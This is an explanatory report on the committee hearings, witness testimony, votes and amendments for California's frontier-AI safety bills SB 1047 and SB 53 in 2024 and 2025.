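# Testimony at California's Legislative Hearings on SB 1047 and SB 53

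## The two bills and the rules of a committee hearing

In 2024 and 2025 the California State Legislature considered two bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, on the safety of frontier models, the largest and most capable artificial intelligence models of their time. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced both. Policy committees in the legislature's two houses, the Senate and the Assembly, held nine hearings on the bills. A witness with a prepared statement normally had two minutes to speak. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

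### What the bills required

SB 1047's contents changed over ten amended versions. The version at the first hearing, in April 2024, applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and any others of similar performance. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for that hearing, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making it significantly easier to create a weapon and cause mass casualties, or making it easier to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could not rule this out had to secure the model against misuse, build in the means to shut it down completely, write and follow a safety protocol, and test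 the model after training. It could not train or release the model while an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The Attorney General could sue and recover up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones.

The bill that reached the governor kept the shutdown capability and the written protocol. It targeted models costing over $100 million to train, and it added outside audits and a state Board of Frontier Models. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the Attorney General, who could hold them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved the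 Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected to the bill's design more than its aim. He wrote that a law limited to the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

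SB 53 requires much less of developers. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates. Such a company must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the staff analysis for the bill's last hearing, gives the definition of that risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law sets no safety standard for the framework, so each company writes its own rules, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for breaking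 them.

Developers above the computing threshold must also publish a report with each new model, though the report can be less detailed if their revenue is below $500 million. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to manage these risks from retaliation if they report a danger. It does not require a shutdown capability or forbid the release of a model.

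Little of this was in the bill at the start. In April 2025, SB 53 consisted of whistleblower protection and a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster that SB 1047 had also proposed, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary for members, *CalCompute* (2025). The duties to publish and report were added in the Assembly that summer, after a working group convened by Newsom had issued its recommendations. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 59 to 7, and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's client advisory, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

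### Authors and sponsors

*Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) defines the sponsor of a California bill as the person or group that brought the idea or the wording to the legislator. The legislator whose name is on the bill is called its author in California and its sponsor in the United States Congress. A California sponsor also campaigns for the bill and usually supplies its witnesses. Government agencies and officials can be sponsors, as well as pressure groups. On the day of SB 1047's first hearing, the same committee heard a bill on home appliances sponsored by the Bay Area's air quality regulator and one on medical debt co-sponsored by the state Attorney General.

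SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research organisation; Encode Justice, a youth movement that Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager in San Jose in 2020; and Economic Security California Action. Encode Justice (by then also known as Encode) and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, and the third sponsor was the Secure AI Project. Most of the people who made the prepared case for Wiener's bills therefore belonged to organisations that had been involved in them from the beginning, and their testimony is best read as advocacy, even when they were experts.

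### How a hearing runs

A new bill goes first to the Rules Committee of the house where it was introduced, which refers it to one or more policy committees. SB 1047 went to Senate Judiciary and Senate Governmental Organization, and later to Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection and Assembly Judiciary, and had to win a vote in each.

Committee staff then write an analysis covering existing law, what the bill would change, the staff's comments, any amendments the committee wants, and the bill's supporters and opponents. The Senate Judiciary analysis of SB 1047 ran to 38 pages. Members may have very little time to read these documents. The Judiciary analysis was dated four days before the hearing, and the Assembly Privacy analysis in June 2024 only one day before, according to FastDemocracy's log of the bill's progress, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models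 Act* (2024). The lists of supporters and opponents may also not reflect the latest version of a bill. In September 2025 the Assembly Privacy staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on SB 53, because the latest amendments had gone into print only late the week before.

Besides support and opposition, a group can take the position "oppose unless amended", which means that it would drop its opposition in return for named changes, or "support if amended". Senator Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, called people at the microphone who were on neither side "tweeners".

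The hearing of 2 April 2024, recorded in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), followed the standard order. Wiener presented the bill first and began by accepting the committee's amendments, including one that fixed a drafting error in the definition of a covered model. He and the committee had therefore settled those changes before any witness spoke. Umberg announced no time limit for Wiener, who spoke for about three times as long as either of his witnesses.

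The two primary witnesses in support, Revanur and Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, spoke next. When Calvin's time ran out, Umberg told him to wrap up, and Calvin added one more sentence. Wiener had also brought Chris Painter, policy director of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, as a technical witness. Technical witnesses make no statement and only answer any questions legislators have.

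Other supporters could then come to the microphone for what Umberg called "me too" testimony, giving only their name, affiliation and position. One of the two who did was Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill. She was limited to a single line because the other two sponsors had taken both speaking places. The opponents followed under the same rules, with the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, as their primary witnesses.

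The legislators then ask questions, and witnesses speak only when someone calls on them. Umberg, for example, invited one of the opponents to explain an objection, but when Wiener offered to have Calvin answer it, Umberg said there was no need for a response at that point. The bill's author then closes, and in this hearing the close was one sentence asking for an aye vote. A member moves the bill and the secretary calls the roll. Absent members can often add their votes later. Umberg had left the room by then, so the vice-chair held the roll open for him with the count at 8–0. The official result is 9–0.

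### Two minutes each

Before the hearing, people asked Umberg to allow more testimony on SB 1047. He refused, though he placed the bill "among the most important" that the committee would consider that year. He said the committee would keep to its usual two witnesses per side because this was the first step in a long process with many later opportunities to speak, and he asked people to send written material instead. Later in the hearing, he said he had received only two letters against the bill and "a bazillion phone calls".

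The limit gave each side four minutes of prepared testimony per hearing. If all four policy committees held to it, each side had a total of sixteen minutes on SB 1047 over three months.

The number of bills explains much of this. SB 1047 was item 16 on that day's agenda. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) reports that the committee heard 83 bills in nine hearings the following year, or about nine per hearing. The rule was still in use on 23 June 2026, when the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, opened a hearing on eight bills by allowing each side two witnesses at two minutes each. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) also shows her directing anyone with more to say to the committee's website and assuring them that "we do read all the letters submitted".

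### Appropriations and the votes

A bill that would cost the state money goes from the policy committees to the Appropriations Committee of the same house, which considers its cost. The Department of Justice expected one version of SB 53 to cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Appropriations puts costly bills on its suspense file and later decides on all of them in one day, passing some, amending some and stopping others. A bill held there goes no further that year, as happened in 2025 to a bill that would have made chatbots disclose that they are not human. SB 1047 and SB 53 each went through the suspense file in both houses and came out with amendments every time.

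The full house votes next, and if the bill passes, it goes through the same process in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree before the bill goes to the governor. The Assembly added a step for SB 53. It amended the bill on the floor on 5 September 2025, then sent it back to the Assembly Privacy committee, which held another hearing the day before the final Assembly vote.

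The table gives every committee hearing on the two bills, from FastDemocracy's log and from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Bill | Date | Committee | Vote (aye–no) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 2 April 2024 | Senate Judiciary | 9–0 | Passed as amended |
| SB 1047 | 23 April 2024 | Senate Governmental Organization | 11–0 | Passed |
| SB 1047 | 6 May 2024 | Senate Appropriations | 7–0 | To suspense file |
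| SB 1047 | 16 May 2024 | Senate Appropriations | 5–0 | Passed as amended |
| SB 1047 | 18 June 2024 | Assembly Privacy | 8–0 | Passed as amended |
| SB 1047 | 2 July 2024 | Assembly Judiciary | 9–1 | Passed as amended |
| SB 1047 | 7 August 2024 | Assembly Appropriations | – | To suspense file |
| SB 1047 | 15 August 2024 | Assembly Appropriations | 11–3 | Passed as amended |
| SB 53 | 25 March 2025 | Senate Governmental Organization | 13–0 | Passed as amended |
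| SB 53 | 8 April 2025 | Senate Judiciary | 13–0 | Passed |
| SB 53 | 21 April 2025 | Senate Appropriations | 6–0 | To suspense file |
| SB 53 | 23 May 2025 | Senate Appropriations | 6–0 | Passed as amended |
| SB 53 | 1 July 2025 | Assembly Judiciary | 12–0 | Passed |
| SB 53 | 16 July 2025 | Assembly Privacy | 10–0 | Passed as amended |
| SB 53 | 20 August 2025 | Assembly Appropriations | – | To suspense file |
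| SB 53 | 29 August 2025 | Assembly Appropriations | 11–1 | Passed as amended |
| SB 53 | 11 September 2025 | Assembly Privacy | 12–1 | Passed |

SB 53's official history records the Assembly Privacy committee's vote on 16 July 2025 as 9–0, but the roll call shows ten ayes, and the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis, lists the ten members by name.

Members who dislike a bill can simply not vote, so a count of zero noes may leave out some opposition. Neither Republican on Senate Judiciary voted on SB 1047, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), and none of the three Republicans on Assembly Privacy did either. Two Republicans who had not voted on SB 1047 later supported SB 53. Roger Niello, one of the two senators, voted for it in April 2025, when it covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute. Diane Dixon, a member of Assembly Privacy,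 voted for it in July and again in September, after duties to publish and report had been added.

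## What witnesses said about SB 1047

Twelve people gave fifteen prepared statements on SB 1047 at the four policy-committee hearings of 2024. Every supporter among them represented one of the bill's three sponsors or a sponsor's sister organisation. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) sent someone to oppose the bill at each hearing. The last column of the table shows the number of "me too" speakers for and against the bill.

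| Hearing | Statements in support | Statements in opposition | "Me too" line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April, Senate Judiciary | Sneha Revanur, Encode Justice; Nathan Calvin, Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Ronak Daylami, CalChamber; Jess Miers, Chamber of Progress | 2–3 |
| 23 April, Senate Governmental Organization | Teri Olle, Economic Security California Action; Sunny Gandhi, Encode Justice | Ben Golombek, CalChamber | 3–1 |
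| 18 June, Assembly Privacy | Revanur; Ari Kagan, Economic Security California Action | Founder of a San Diego weather-forecasting firm; Daylami | 4–10 |
| 2 July, Assembly Judiciary | Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety; Gandhi | Laura Bennett, CalChamber; Ion Stoica, University of California, Berkeley | 6–11 |

CalMatters misspells Miers's name as "Jess Meyers" in its transcript of the first hearing and does not name the weather firm's founder in its transcript of the third.

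None of the leading AI companies sent anyone to testify or to join the line at the microphone. The April and June staff analyses do not list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft as supporters or opponents. The companies left the speaking to trade associations. Miers did not mention who belonged to the Chamber of Progress, so Wiener told the committee that its members included Google, Meta and Amazon.

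Two people came closer to speaking for AI developers. Stoica, who testified as a Berkeley professor, had co-founded Databricks and two other companies that sell AI products. On 23 April, Wiener cited a letter of support from Imbue, a startup he said the bill would cover, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). Imbue is on the list of supporters in April but not in June.

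Daylami, CalChamber's main witness, was chief consultant to the Assembly Privacy committee before becoming a lobbyist, according to the biography published by CalChamber (2024). The same committee heard Daylami's testimony in June.

### The danger, and who vouched for it

Supporters were asking for rules against dangers that no existing model posed. On 18 June, Kagan described the loss of the state's electric grid or another pandemic as "risks that current models do not pose but the next generation may". Calvin pointed to the speed of progress, saying that four years earlier OpenAI's GPT models had struggled to count to ten, and that such systems could now write software and steer robots.

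Some of the examples given at the hearings involved harms or models outside the bill's scope. Revanur talked about classmates addicted to social media, and about two new OpenAI systems, one that generated realistic video and one that imitated voices. These harms were far smaller than those the bill addressed. Wiener told the second committee about a model that had generated tens of thousands of new toxins in 2022, some of them as dangerous as the worst nerve agents. This was a much better example of the harm, but the bill would not have covered the model because it applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In 2024 the largest models were believed to have used about a tenth of that. CalChamber and its allies had argued in writing that small models could be more dangerous than large ones, which Newsom later gave as one of his reasons for the veto.

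The supporters' best-known authorities were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI. Calvin described them as winners of "the computer science equivalent of the Nobel Prize" and said, accurately, that both had publicly endorsed the bill's approach. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the first hearing, quotes Hinton calling the approach "very sensible" and Bengio calling it practical. Neither testified, so legislators could not ask them about particular clauses. Wiener referred to such support again on 23 April and 18 June without giving names. By June the text had changed a good deal from the version Hinton and Bengio had praised.

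The Senate staff also cited the two scientists to rebut the Chamber of Progress, which had written in a letter that the bill's "nightmare scenarios" had no basis in reality. Miers was milder in person and said the bill raised "legitimate concerns about AI development".

Only two witnesses introduced themselves as AI researchers, and both appeared at the last hearing. Hendrycks described his work to the committee, including a mathematical function used in ChatGPT and a test built with the company Scale AI and related to weapons of mass destruction, but he did not report any test results. He argued that technical research would not be enough unless the law also gave companies a reason to put safety first.

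### Voluntary promises and binding duties

Supporters repeatedly pointed out that the companies had already promised to do much of what the bill required. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had made commitments at the White House in July 2023, and more promises followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Gandhi told the Assembly Judiciary committee that the bill was "simply codifying what the industry itself acknowledges as best practices", according to CalMatters' transcript.

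Kagan argued that even a company that meant to keep its promises might want a law, because careful companies fall behind careless ones when testing is voluntary.

Gandhi's word "simply" is an overstatement, because SB 1047 went further than the White House commitments. The commitments quoted by the Senate staff include testing by the company and outside experts before release, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They do not include SB 1047's requirements for a shutdown capability and certification under penalty of perjury, its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, or its fines. CalChamber warned that the fines could reach "many millions". For a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding labour, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

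The opponents did not deny that companies had promised to test their models. Bennett said CalChamber's members took safety seriously but disagreed with how the bill tried to achieve it.

### Vague or impossible requirements

Daylami told the first committee that the requirements were "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". The main example was the "positive safety determination", a finding that a developer could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability in its model. CalChamber's coalition had written that this created a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer needs to train a model to test it but could not train it without first finding it safe.

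The Senate staff replied that this was a misreading of the bill. They said the bill did not require the determination, and a developer that could not make it could still train the model with safeguards in place. They expected most developers to be in that position. The coalition again described the determination as a requirement in its letter of 8 May, published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024).

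The argument got more support in the Assembly. By then the bill called the same sort of finding a "limited duty exemption". *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoted CalChamber's catch-22 and agreed that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist. But its solution, which was not what CalChamber had wanted, was to abolish the exemption so that every developer of a covered model would have to assess the model's risks.

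The complaint about vagueness was stronger. The April version of the bill also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, judged by "commonly used" benchmarks. The Senate staff asked who would decide which benchmarks those were. They also called the duty to follow industry best practice "arguably overly vague."

Miers went further and said it was impossible to build a system "devoid of potential hazards", partly because developers do not fully understand how their own models reach decisions. But the bill required developers to guard against unreasonable risks of a few very large harms, not to remove every hazard, although its list of harms ended with an open category of "comparably severe" threats. And if developers do not fully understand their models, that is at least as good a reason to test them as to oppose the bill.

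In June, Daylami objected that the shutdown requirement had no limiting principle, so a developer might have to switch off harmless uses of a model along with dangerous ones. The definition of a shutdown covered the whole model and every copy the developer controlled, but the developer's own safety protocol would set out when to use it, except where a court ordered one. Daylami was speaking about amendments that CalChamber was still reading.

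### Liability for misuse by others

All four CalChamber statements objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. On 2 April, Daylami gave the example of a user who "jailbreaks" a model, or tricks it into ignoring its safeguards. Three weeks later Golombek, standing in for an absent colleague, made the same points in much the same words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows that Wiener had amended the bill twice between those two statements. Golombek still attacked "positive safety determinations", although Wiener had just described the limited duty exemption.

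Bennett compared the bill to making the designer of a powerful engine certify that nobody could misuse it to build a dangerous vehicle, and then holding the designer "automatically liable" for any harm. The comparison misdescribed the bill, which required a developer to put reasonable safeguards in place rather than guarantee an outcome. The developer certified, under penalty of perjury, that it had complied with the law. The annual certificate also had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, so it could not have been a promise that there were none.

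Wiener also oversimplified the bill when he told the Assembly Privacy committee that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophic harm. The text also allowed legal action over an imminent threat to public safety.

The opponents had a better point about altered models. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for copies that other people had fine-tuned (trained further on new data) until the extra training passed 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model covered. The Assembly staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning. They cited leaked figures, possibly unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. According to OpenAI, its models start to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The staff put that at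 roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the leaked figure for GPT-4.

This mattered most for open-source models, which anyone can download and change. Stoica predicted that if the bill passed, everyone would be using foreign open-source models within a year, probably from China. He said three of the six best on Chatbot Arena, a ranking run by his own group at Berkeley, already came from there. The June amendments had addressed one of open-source developers' fears by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. The duty to take reasonable safeguards against harm from altered copies had no such limit. Stoica did not mention a particular clause, but this one could well have discouraged a company from releasing a very large model openly.

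He also predicted that doctoral students would leave for China or the Gulf to escape "arbitrary limitations". That prediction is harder to believe, because university laboratories were far below the bill's threshold. Olle had told the Senate in April that a leading AI laboratory at Stanford had 68 of the specialised chips used for this research, while Meta planned to buy 350,000.

### Waiting for Congress

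The opponents also argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Daylami asked for national consistency. Golombek said states should wait for the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the federal standards agency, to finish its work, after which California could consider safety protocols based on the institute's standards.

Before any opponent spoke, Wiener said that Congress had failed to pass laws on social media and data privacy despite support from both parties, and that he saw no sign AI would be different. Revanur and Gandhi said the responsibility fell to California because Congress was not acting.

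The two sides were closer on substance than this suggests. SB 1047 took its threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order, and the April version required developers to follow NIST's guidance, though by June they only had to consider it. The coalition pointed out that Biden's order already made companies report their safety tests to the federal government. Wiener replied on 23 April that a president could revoke an executive order "in a heartbeat", and President Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025.

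### Large firms and new ones

Both sides claimed to be defending small companies. Miers called the bill a "regulatory moat" around the established firms. The argument depended on how the bill treated "derivative" models, which are copies or modified versions of an existing model. The bill exempted these from most of its duties, but it did not exempt new models of the same size. Miers broke off mid-sentence before finishing the argument, but the Chamber of Progress had given the rest in its letter, where it argued that companies would build on the largest firms' models instead of training their own, leaving fewer competitors.

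At the hearing, Wiener replied that the Chamber of Progress represented "the big tech companies" and that many startups supported the bill. That was a fair reason to be suspicious of the group, but it did not answer its argument. He gave a better answer in his written reply in the staff analysis, where he said that the duties applied only to a handful of developers training models that cost over $100 million, and that the great majority of startups would have no new duties.

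The size threshold addressed most of Miers's argument, since a startup training an ordinary model was exempt whether or not the model was derivative. The argument still applied to a well-funded newcomer trying to match the largest firms. In April, the $100 million figure was Wiener's estimate and not part of the definition, so a company that found a cheaper way to equal a 10^26 model might have been covered. The June text added the cost threshold. The exemption for derivative models was faulty, though not quite in the way Miers had described. Assembly staff noticed that a developer could escape the rules by copying its own model onto other machines and calling the copy a derivative. The committee closed this loophole.

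Olle argued that the bill would help small firms. A few companies controlled the computing power that AI research needs, and SB 1047 would require them to publish their prices and would create CalCompute for everyone else. Even the Chamber of Progress praised CalCompute. But the bill left its funding to donations, grants and state budget money, so it did not guarantee researchers any particular amount of computing power.

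On 18 June each side brought the founder of a small company. Kagan, who spoke for the supporters, had started a firm that makes donation software for charities. The opponents' founder ran a San Diego company that forecasts the weather in thousands of small areas for farmers, wineries and conservation groups. This founder told the committee that "in all honesty" the bill would not cover the company's model, but feared it could affect small firms indirectly. Small firms adapt large models made by others, and might lose access to one if its developer had to shut it down because somebody else had misused it.

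A shutdown could have affected a firm using a model on the developer's own computers, but not a firm running its own downloaded copy, because the June text limited shutdown to copies under the developer's control. Later, in answer to a question, the founder said the company might one day spend $100 million on training, and worried that it would be liable if an arsonist used its forecasts to choose a dry day. The June text excluded harms caused by information that was already publicly accessible, and that exclusion would cover most weather forecasts.

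### The line at the microphone

Only four people lined up to oppose the bill at the two Senate hearings, but ten did at the hearing on 18 June and eleven at the one on 2 July. The 2 July group included a representative of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Few people spoke in support of SB 1047 at the June hearing. Representatives of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action went first, followed by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. A representative of the service workers' union SEIU had another commitment at the same time and arrived after the opponents had finished.

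Most of the opponents represented business groups, among them TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council, the National Federation of Independent Business and an association of fuel retailers. Two opposed the bill unless it was amended: BSA, a software industry group, and California Life Sciences, which wanted an exemption for its field. One engineer spoke only for himself and said he had used AI to help staff nursing homes during the pandemic.

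In the middle of this line, a representative of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gave the group's position as "support if amended". Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said, "Threw me off there, EFF." The representative did not say what the group wanted changed. The staff analysis lists EFF and Oakland Privacy under the same position but does not summarize their arguments.

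## What legislators asked, and what changed in SB 1047

Several amendments to SB 1047 began as questions from Umberg at the first hearing, on 2 April 2024. Near the end, he raised a series of points with Wiener, some of them "lawyer to lawyer". They had already discussed many of these in private, and Umberg repeated them so that they would be "clear on the record", according to CalMatters. Wiener agreed to work on the legal problems, and on 23 April he began his presentation to the next committee by listing the amendments that had followed.

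### Umberg's legal questions

The table compares five of Umberg's legal points with the list in CalMatters' transcript of 23 April. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full damages from any one of the parties at fault.

| Umberg's point, 2 April | Amendment, 23 April | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The bill excused good-faith errors but not reliance on an unreasonable safety finding, and the two rules seemed to conflict | Clarified how the two rules interact | Yes |
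| Under joint and several liability, a company 1 per cent at fault might have to pay for everything | Deleted the provision, since existing law already imposes such liability | In form only |
| The bill made no provision for punitive damages | Made clear that the Attorney General could seek them | Yes |
| The Judicial Council, not a state agency, normally writes jury instructions | Clarified the council's authority | Yes |
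| The Attorney General needed "reasonable cause" to sue, which the law does not define | None | No |

Wiener said he had no intention of removing joint and several liability "from the equation", so the company with 1 per cent of the blame was no better off. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) still listed "reasonable cause" and joint and several liability among the bill's terms, along with a rule against companies structuring themselves to avoid paying.

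No witness had raised any of the five points at the hearing. The amendment on punitive damages made the bill stricter, which none of the opponents wanted.

Umberg also did not believe the state could have everything running by 1 January 2025. Wiener was willing to delay some parts of the bill but not the safety tests. The list of 23 April did not address the deadline. Umberg said he had been told that computing power would soon be an outdated measure, and suggested letting the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state office, change it. Wiener said he had not really considered that. In June the Assembly Privacy committee gave the division this power from 2027. Its staff reasoned that smaller models might become dangerous and that models above the threshold might prove harmless. They did not mention Umberg, so they may have reached the idea independently.

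The opponents got less from the same hearing. Miers told Umberg that new companies might cross the threshold within two years because computing power was growing so quickly. Umberg called this "a legitimate concern" and asked for "language, not a concept", meaning wording he could put into the bill. He had just complained that the opposition had sent two letters and made a great many phone calls. Wiener immediately said he was not agreeing to amendments on this point, because he thought the argument was wrong. The cost threshold came later, and the hearing transcripts do not show that opponents supplied its wording.

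### Whether the state could do the job

Senator Dave Min, who had a background in banking, doubted that California could regulate AI well. He said that state banking regulators earn less than federal ones, and that nobody was pleased with how California's regulators had handled the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. He feared that companies would treat compliance as a formality, and that lobbyists would then cite the law in Washington as a reason not to pass a stronger federal law. He asked Wiener to consider a bill limited to what the state could do well, but voted for the existing one.

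Wiener replied that the state would set rules and the Attorney General could sue companies that broke them, but the state would not license models or approve them in advance. This answered only part of Min's objection, because the Attorney General would still need people who could tell a good safety test from a bad one.

Senator Aisha Wahab, who had worked in technology, agreed that governments could not compete with private companies for staff. But unlike Min, she concluded that the state had to start investing somewhere, and she moved the bill. Niello doubted that California could prevent these harms if other states and countries did nothing. He said he had not "gotten to yes yet".

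The staffing question came up again on 18 June, when Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin said her work on cybersecurity had shown how hard such experts are to hire. She suggested giving the Frontier Model Division fewer functions or relying more on federal standards. Wiener said the state would have to pay competitive salaries, and that the division's duties were "quite doable". But the amendments he had accepted that day gave it two more duties, accrediting auditors and adjusting the computing thresholds.

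Scott Wilk, the Republican vice-chair of both Senate committees, explained in public why he had changed his mind. He had abstained on 2 April because he thought the subject was over many members' heads. By 23 April he had read about AI and decided it was potentially very dangerous. "I really would rather err on the side of safety than innovation," he said. He also repeated Wiener's argument that the federal government was not acting, but he did not mention any witness's testimony.

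### What safety tests cost

Wiener brought Chris Painter of METR to three of the four policy hearings as a technical witness. Legislators called on him once, on 18 June, after Irwin asked how long it takes to test a model for catastrophic dangers and what the testing involves.

Painter began by saying that METR takes no position on legislation and did not sponsor the bill. According to CalMatters' transcript, Painter's "impression" was that, at least for the models then available, testing takes "single-digit weeks" to produce early evidence that a model lacks the hazardous capabilities described in the bill. Painter put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars to single-digit millions, and said it varied between companies because methods were still emerging and there were many ways to run the tests.

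Painter put the cost of the tests, "conservatively", at a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. The range runs from $100,000, or 0.1 per cent of that amount, to $9 million, or 9 per cent. If the tests cost the same for a model that took $1 billion to train, the share would be between 0.01 and 0.9 per cent.

These figures were the only estimate of testing costs from any witness. They weaken the claim that testing was impractical, but to comply with the bill a developer would also have had to pay for security, audits and legal advice. Painter also described the easier case, in which the tests find nothing. A company that found a dangerous capability would have had to add safeguards and probably test again.

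Irwin then asked the opponents what would happen if the bill slowed development. Daylami worried that companies would develop AI in neighbouring states instead. Wiener pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it trained its models, so moving to another state would not have exempted it.

### The June amendments

The limit on the shutdown duty is the clearest example of an amendment made in response to outside critics. CalChamber had complained in writing that Wiener's earlier attempt to narrow the duty was hard to interpret. The Assembly Privacy committee exempted copies outside the developer's control and let developers build the shutdown into the hardware that runs a model instead of the model itself. Bauer-Kahan said the committee had heard the concern from the open-source community. Wiener also credited those critics on 2 July, though he said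 the change only made explicit what he had always intended.

Other amendments made the bill stricter. They required outside audits starting in 2028 and banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An earlier version had told developers to "refrain" from doing so, but the staff changed the wording after consulting a dictionary and concluding that "refrain" might only require developers to try.

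The changes arrived so late that CalChamber was still reading them at the hearing on 18 June. The vice-chair, Joe Patterson, said that the day before, he had seen people outside his office trying to work out what the changes meant, and that he had not had time to hear from everyone affected. Bauer-Kahan apologised for the timing and said her staff had been sending emails late into the night.

Bauer-Kahan asked why companies that would have to meet the European Union's AI Act, which she believed was much stricter, could not also meet SB 1047. Daylami said CalChamber had not had time to compare the two. Two weeks later, Bennett told the next committee that CalChamber was still analysing another set of amendments.

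Wiener argued that the bill's liability was far narrower than existing law, under which anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer. Patterson asked whether the bill would stop those lawsuits. "No, it does not," said Wiener. The bill would therefore have added a new liability to the existing one. Patterson asked on 2 July why it was needed, and Wiener said that it defined a specific responsibility to do the testing, which might prevent the harm that leads to other lawsuits.

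At that last hearing, Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked the opponents whether it was safe to rely on voluntary promises, and whether they had signed any. Stoica did not say who had signed. He objected that the bill dealt with "hypothetical risks" and proposed that the state fund a research institute to study how models work and publish tests for them. He said public and commercial pressure would make companies use credible tests, and the state could require them later. This was the most concrete alternative any opponent offered in the four hearings. In reply, Hendrycks said that Meta had disbanded its responsible AI team and that safety staff had been leaving OpenAI, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

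Some members missed this exchange. Legislators kept walking in and out to attend other committees, and Wiener apologised to the audience for this during the hearing.

### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Hendrycks did not mention in his testimony on 2 July that he had co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that launched publicly two weeks later. On 19 July the online publication Pirate Wires (2024) reported that he might have a significant conflict of interest, because the advocacy arm of his research centre had helped draft SB 1047 and Gray Swan's tools seemed suited to producing the audit data the bill would require.

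Gray Swan replied that it was not an auditing company and would not become one, and that its business did not depend on the bill. It said Hendrycks would still give up his entire stake, to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict, and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) also reported his promise to divest. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the sponsors, valued the stake at about $20 million.

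The accusation had some basis. The June amendments required audits, and a company selling tools to test AI models could have gained from that even if it did no auditing itself. Hendrycks removed the financial interest by giving up his stake, but only after he had testified. Stoica had named his own four companies in his opening statement.

### Letters and the August amendments

The large AI companies did not testify but sent letters. Meta and Google sent Wiener their objections in June, as did the startup investor Y Combinator and more than a hundred startups. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-source models. On 6 August, the National Venture Capital Association wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it shared the goal of safe AI but warned of "severe unintended consequences" for innovation (NVCA, 2024). OpenAI wrote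 on 21 August, after the committee had made its amendments, that the federal government should regulate frontier AI.

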